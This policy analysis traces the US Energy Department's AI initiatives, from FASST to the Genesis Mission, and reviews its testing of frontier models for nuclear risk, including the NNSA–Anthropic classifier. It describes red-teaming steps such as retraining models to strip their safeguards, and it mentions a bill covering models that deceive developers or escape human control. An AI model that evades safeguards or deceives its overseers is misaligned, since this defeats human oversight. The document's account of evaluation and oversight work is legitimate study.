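| A large AI program at the laboratories | Laboratory meetings from 2019 | Endorsed it |
| FASST | The laboratories' 2023 report and Turk's testimony | Endorsed the roadmap |
| Foundation models for science, energy and security | The executive order | Requested money from Congress |
| 500 new AI researchers | The executive order | Promoted the target |
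| CET | A proposal under discussion by September 2023, then the executive order | Opened the office and requested $5 million |

Granholm mainly endorsed other people's proposals and took them to Congress. That required some authority, since CET needed a secretary willing to open and fund it. She may also have shaped the plans in private, but nothing in her public statements or the bill shows that she originated FASST.

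### After Granholm: the Genesis Mission

Hoisie, a computing leader at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, presented a "FASST 2.0 concept" on 23 January 2025, three days after President Trump took office. A second copy of his funding slide had question marks in place of the dollar amounts. The goals now included "a new era of US energy leadership" and advanced nuclear deterrence, whereas the earlier goals had included speeding up the energy transition.

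The order of work also changed. Scientists would first try the best commercial models on DOE's hardest problems, and the results would help decide where DOE should invest. The laboratories planned to start on 28 February with a session using an OpenAI model. This sensibly answered the old question of why DOE should build its own models, because DOE could then spend its money where commercial models fell short.

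Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The mission, led by Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Like FASST, it combines laboratory data, supercomputers, new scientific models and company partnerships. In *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the department promises "the world's most powerful scientific platform", close to the phrase in the FASST roadmap. The similar wording does not prove that one plan grew out of the other, since government programs often make such boasts.

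The laboratories are a more likely link between FASST and Genesis. IFP found that Genesis's 26 challenges came largely from the laboratories' existing projects. Many of the same people were probably involved in both programs, but that would not make Genesis a renamed FASST, let alone Granholm's program.

Genesis also differs from FASST in its challenges, which include faster permitting, nuclear cleanup, finding oil and gas, and deploying more nuclear weapons. Companies have a larger role in Genesis. At least 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA, had signed agreements with DOE by the time of IFP's analysis. Members of the Genesis consortium are expected to contribute computing power, use of their models or expertise in return for access to DOE's data and facilities. IFP pointed out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, and thought Genesis's 26 challenges were too many.

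Genesis, unlike FASST, received funding. The 2025 tax and spending law gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI for science, under a section titled "Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models", according to Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025). NNSA received another $115 million. In December 2025 Gil announced the first $320 million in programs, for a shared computing platform and groups building scientific models, FedScoop reported. DOE then offered $294 million for research on the challenges. It had selected 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). If the $294 million covered them all, each received about $1 million on average, which is normal for a research grant but far too little to train a frontier model.

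The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 government agencies, not DOE alone. IFP found that most of the $614 million in DOE's first two rounds came from its regular budget, so much of it was not new money for science.

The administration's fiscal 2027 request would shift the balance from general science toward AI. The administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support Genesis and buy AI supercomputers. It also proposed cutting the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, to $7.14 billion, according to the Department of Energy's budget documents. When IFP wrote, the House had signaled that it would not provide the extra money and the Senate had not decided. In Zhang's (2026) interview, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*,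 Gil rejected reports that his office was already diverting research funds to Genesis.

CET's fate is less clear. The executive order that required it was revoked in January 2025, and the bill that would have made it permanent failed. According to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the new AI and quantum office coordinates work among the government, laboratories and industry. That coordination was much of CET's job, but the overlap does not establish that the new office replaced CET.

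## Testing frontier models for nuclear and other security risks

NNSA began testing a commercial AI model for nuclear risk in April 2024, a month before Turk announced FASST. It needed a model, which a willing company could supply, as well as a secure place to run it and people who understood nuclear weapons, so it didn't have to wait for Congress to fund new supercomputers.

### Why nuclear risk is DOE's strongest case

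A company can hire biologists to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. It can also hire nuclear experts, but those experts can't use what they learned in classified work. For its o1 model, OpenAI had nine specialists question a version it had not yet trained to refuse dangerous requests. Its nuclear tests used sensitive but unclassified information.

Even the results of a better test could reveal secrets. If a government tester marks one answer as wrong and another as dangerously accurate, the company learns something about weapon design. A company that wrote its own answer key could produce restricted information, because the US government has long held that weapon-design information is restricted even when someone outside the government works it out.

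DOE's expertise is harder to replace in nuclear testing of AI models than anywhere else, though nuclear weapons may not be where AI adds the most danger. A bomb maker needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, argues in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that physical barriers and established security reduce the nuclear risk substantially, unlike in biology and cybersecurity, but it still wants companies to assess the risk.

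### How an evaluation works

Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, described in outline the testing system he wanted NNSA to build:

1. The developer transfers the model to a secure government facility, under legal and technical protections for both sides.
2. Software puts a regularly updated set of questions to the model. Some tests can use restricted nuclear data and classified information about threats.
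3. Experts question the model themselves, trying different approaches when it refuses or gives a poor answer.
4. Where appropriate, testers modify the model, for example with extra training, and test it again. This shows what it might do for someone who had removed its safeguards.

A useful test must also compare what a person can do with the model to what the same person could do without it. Evaluators call the difference "uplift". Without this comparison, testers may count a fact from a public textbook as a new danger.

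NNSA's work with Anthropic is the best-documented example. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in what Anthropic believed was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had come out in June 2024 and the pilot was due to run until February 2025, so much of the testing took place after the model's public release.

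After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, written so that people without access to the underlying secrets could use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. They then tested it on hundreds of invented prompts, so NNSA didn't have to reveal secrets and Anthropic didn't have to hand over users' conversations.

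Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries in this test and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, whereas in real use almost none are. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that flagged none of those 80 could still wrongly flag nearly 4% of harmless prompts in general. Even a 1% rate would produce 100 false alarms in 10,000 harmless conversations.

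The classifier raised some false alarms once it was monitoring real users. It flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, which Anthropic found harmless after reviewing groups of flagged conversations together. It also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. These results are encouraging for spotting misuse, but they don't measure how much Claude could help someone build a bomb, and Anthropic's account includes no findings on that from NNSA's red teaming.

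DOE's publicly announced testbeds had little to do with this work. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces New Actions to Enhance America's Global Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published that April, listed only one AI testbed, PolicyAI, a language-model project for software to speed up environmental reviews. DOE had also launched a website of its AI tools and scientific models and begun studying how AI failures or misuse could threaten the power grid, but neither project provided a place to test a company's chatbot for weapons risks.

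### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden's memorandum (NSM-25), signed on 24 October 2024, gave NNSA's testing a formal mandate. It made the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body, the government's main contact for AI developers. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting on their own. Biden explicitly excluded nuclear risk from the institute's tests and assigned DOE to lead that testing. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified cyber tests.

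DOE's testing tasks had these deadlines:

| Task | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Seek to develop, mainly through NNSA, the ability to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks | 120 days | 21 February 2025 |
| Use it to complete initial evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model | 180 days | 22 April 2025 |
| Plan future classified chemical and biological tests with Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | 210 days | 22 May 2025 |
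| Start a pilot project for such tests | 270 days | 21 July 2025 |
| Send the President a first annual report on nuclear and radiological evaluations | 270 days | 21 July 2025 |

All of these dates fell after Biden left office. McKenzie (2024), in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security*, noted that this left much of the work to the next administration's discretion. The 30-day limit began only when NNSA had the model at the right classification level, and negotiating access and moving the model beforehand could take much longer. The testing provisions also did not compel any company to take part.

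Granholm responded the next day in the Department of Energy's press release *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). She said the department would "harness frontier AI for our science, energy and national security mission" and ensure the country had the infrastructure to power it. She also stressed US leadership in the most advanced models, but did not mention testing. In the same release, Hruby, NNSA's head, said the government had "a responsibility to evaluate [AI's] potential impacts". Staff often draft such quotations, so the contrast may reflect only how the department divided the subject between the two officials. But in her other speeches, too, Granholm mentioned power supply more often than testing.

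The release also overstated DOE's role in some tasks. It said DOE would "lead efforts" to speed up permits for AI infrastructure, but Biden gave that job to the White House chief of staff's office, working with DOE. The release was right, though, that DOE would lead the testing of AI models for nuclear risks.

### The agreement with Commerce and the TRAINS taskforce

On 30 October DOE and Commerce announced an agreement, signed earlier that year, to work together on AI safety research and testing. They planned classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks and research on protecting personal and commercial data. Granholm addressed safety more directly than before, saying in the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) that the government was "committed to advancing AI safety" and that the partnership would let Americans benefit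 from AI with confidence.

Each department presented itself as the one providing help. DOE's announcement described the laboratories as providing expertise to the AI Safety Institute, while the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department and DOE Sign Memorandum of Understanding* described the institute as providing expertise to the laboratories. Both accounts could be true, since Commerce's staff specialized in testing AI and the laboratories had more people who understood the weapons.

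The AI Safety Institute set up a broader group on 20 November, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its members included DOE and ten of its laboratories, as well as the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests and run joint red-teaming exercises in areas including nuclear security and critical infrastructure, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). The institute, which was part of the Commerce Department, chaired the taskforce, while DOE supplied many of the specialists.

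### Should DOE or Commerce do the testing?

Hruby argued that DOE was "unique among federal agencies" in combining science with national security. That is a good reason to have it test models for nuclear risks, but a less convincing one for other risks. Other departments know a great deal about disease, and the NSA knows more than DOE about cyberattacks. DOE has no obvious advantage in judging whether a model is deceiving its developers.

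DOE can offer secure buildings and staff with security clearances for classified chemical and biological tests. But other countries might mistake secret biological tests at a nuclear weapons agency for weapons research. Biden's memorandum required the planners to guard against that misunderstanding. Involving health agencies and keeping as much of the work as possible unclassified makes this easier.

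Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. In October 2026 Mingyan Liu argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* that an agency has too much authority if it both sets a standard and decides which models meet it, without outside checks. Liu was criticizing NSA's role in a newer testing plan, but DOE would face the same objection if it wrote and scored secret tests alone. Liu wanted federally funded research centers outside the deciding agencies to assess the standards. Most of DOE's laboratories are legally such centers, so they could check another agency's work, but they would make poor independent judges of DOE's own.

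Commerce has an advantage in dealing with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST, the institute's parent agency, access to major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). With one contact, a developer doesn't have to negotiate separately with every agency, which should speed up testing. But this arrangement could slow nuclear tests if NNSA had to wait for Commerce to arrange access.

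The worry about DOE both building and judging frontier AI became more serious after Granholm left. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running by August 2025 on a classified supercomputer that the weapons laboratories shared. NNSA later asked AI developers how they could help it build and deploy classified models, with responses due in January 2026. An official who found a serious danger in OpenAI's model would be criticizing a supplier, and perhaps a partner in building the next system. DOE could reduce the conflict by keeping its testers separate from the people who buy and build models, but both groups would still report to the same secretary.

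Commerce also has a conflict of interest, since part of its job is to promote American business. In November 2026 the AP reported that officials at its testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, raising doubts about the center's independence (carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

Biden's division of the work between DOE and Commerce still looks better than giving it all to either department. DOE should lead on nuclear risk because its testers have the expertise. For most other risks, Commerce can deal with the companies and bring in DOE's laboratories when a test needs classified information or a secure computer.

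### What survived after January 2025

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he ended DOE's task under it of developing evaluation tools. He left Biden's memorandum formally in place for more than 16 months, so all of the DOE deadlines in the table passed while it was in force. Biden required DOE to send its annual assessments to the President but not to publish them, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the work DOE completed.

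On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), whose public text does not mention testing models for nuclear risk. It directs DOE and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect American AI from theft and other threats, and these may include joint red-team exercises. DOE must also develop national-security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption.

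NNSA no longer has a public presidential mandate to lead tests of frontier models for nuclear risks. The new memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September, which could include a task to run such tests. NNSA may also be able to keep testing under its general responsibility for preventing nuclear proliferation.

Federal testing now centers on cybersecurity. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and let NSA's director decide which models are covered. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out mandatory licensing under this process and gives NIST a consulting role, but doesn't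 name DOE.

The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary system could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out or the review was too short. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, so the government had not relied only on cooperation. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not made it public by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

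Commerce's AI Safety Institute also survived. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and, more recently, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October 2026 Scale AI published a chemistry test, developed with the center, of 600 questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. About 30 frontier models averaged roughly 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous. The government chose chemistry as the subject, so Commerce was still pursuing weapons risks beyond cybersecurity. In November it sought comments on NIST's draft guidance for measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

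DOE's work with companies also continued, though a political dispute put part of it in doubt. Los Alamos National Laboratory had worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing o1's reasoning. NNSA and Anthropic announced their classifier in August 2025. PBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported that Trump gave the order to every agency on 27 February 2026, after a clash over AI safeguards. Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that DOE said it was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology.

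The episode exposed a weakness in voluntary testing, since a dispute over military use could disrupt separate work to prevent nuclear misuse. Moving the tests to Commerce would not have solved this problem, because the order covered all agencies. A law that required testing and protected it from procurement disputes might have solved it.

### Proposals to put testing in DOE by law

The 2024 Department of Energy AI Act would have established FASST and required DOE to evaluate AI risks, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced a much tougher bill, S. 2938. It would give DOE 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting rule.

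The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers to take part in testing and, if DOE asked, hand over code, training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who deployed a covered model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, but the model would not have to pass the tests.

The sponsors wanted to track risks to national security, civil liberties and jobs, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office. The bill also covers models that deceive their developers or escape human control. DOE would have to propose options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalization, and recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. The program would end after seven years unless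 Congress renewed it.

This goes far beyond the nuclear expertise that makes DOE a natural tester. DOE could run classified tests for loss of control, but it would have to hire people who can design them, and it has no special knowledge of AI's effects on jobs. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out that the bill provides no new funding. It also argued that mandatory disclosure backed by fines would in practice be regulation, even though the bill does not formally make DOE a regulator.

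The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's bill tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, still showed no further action in June 2026. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.
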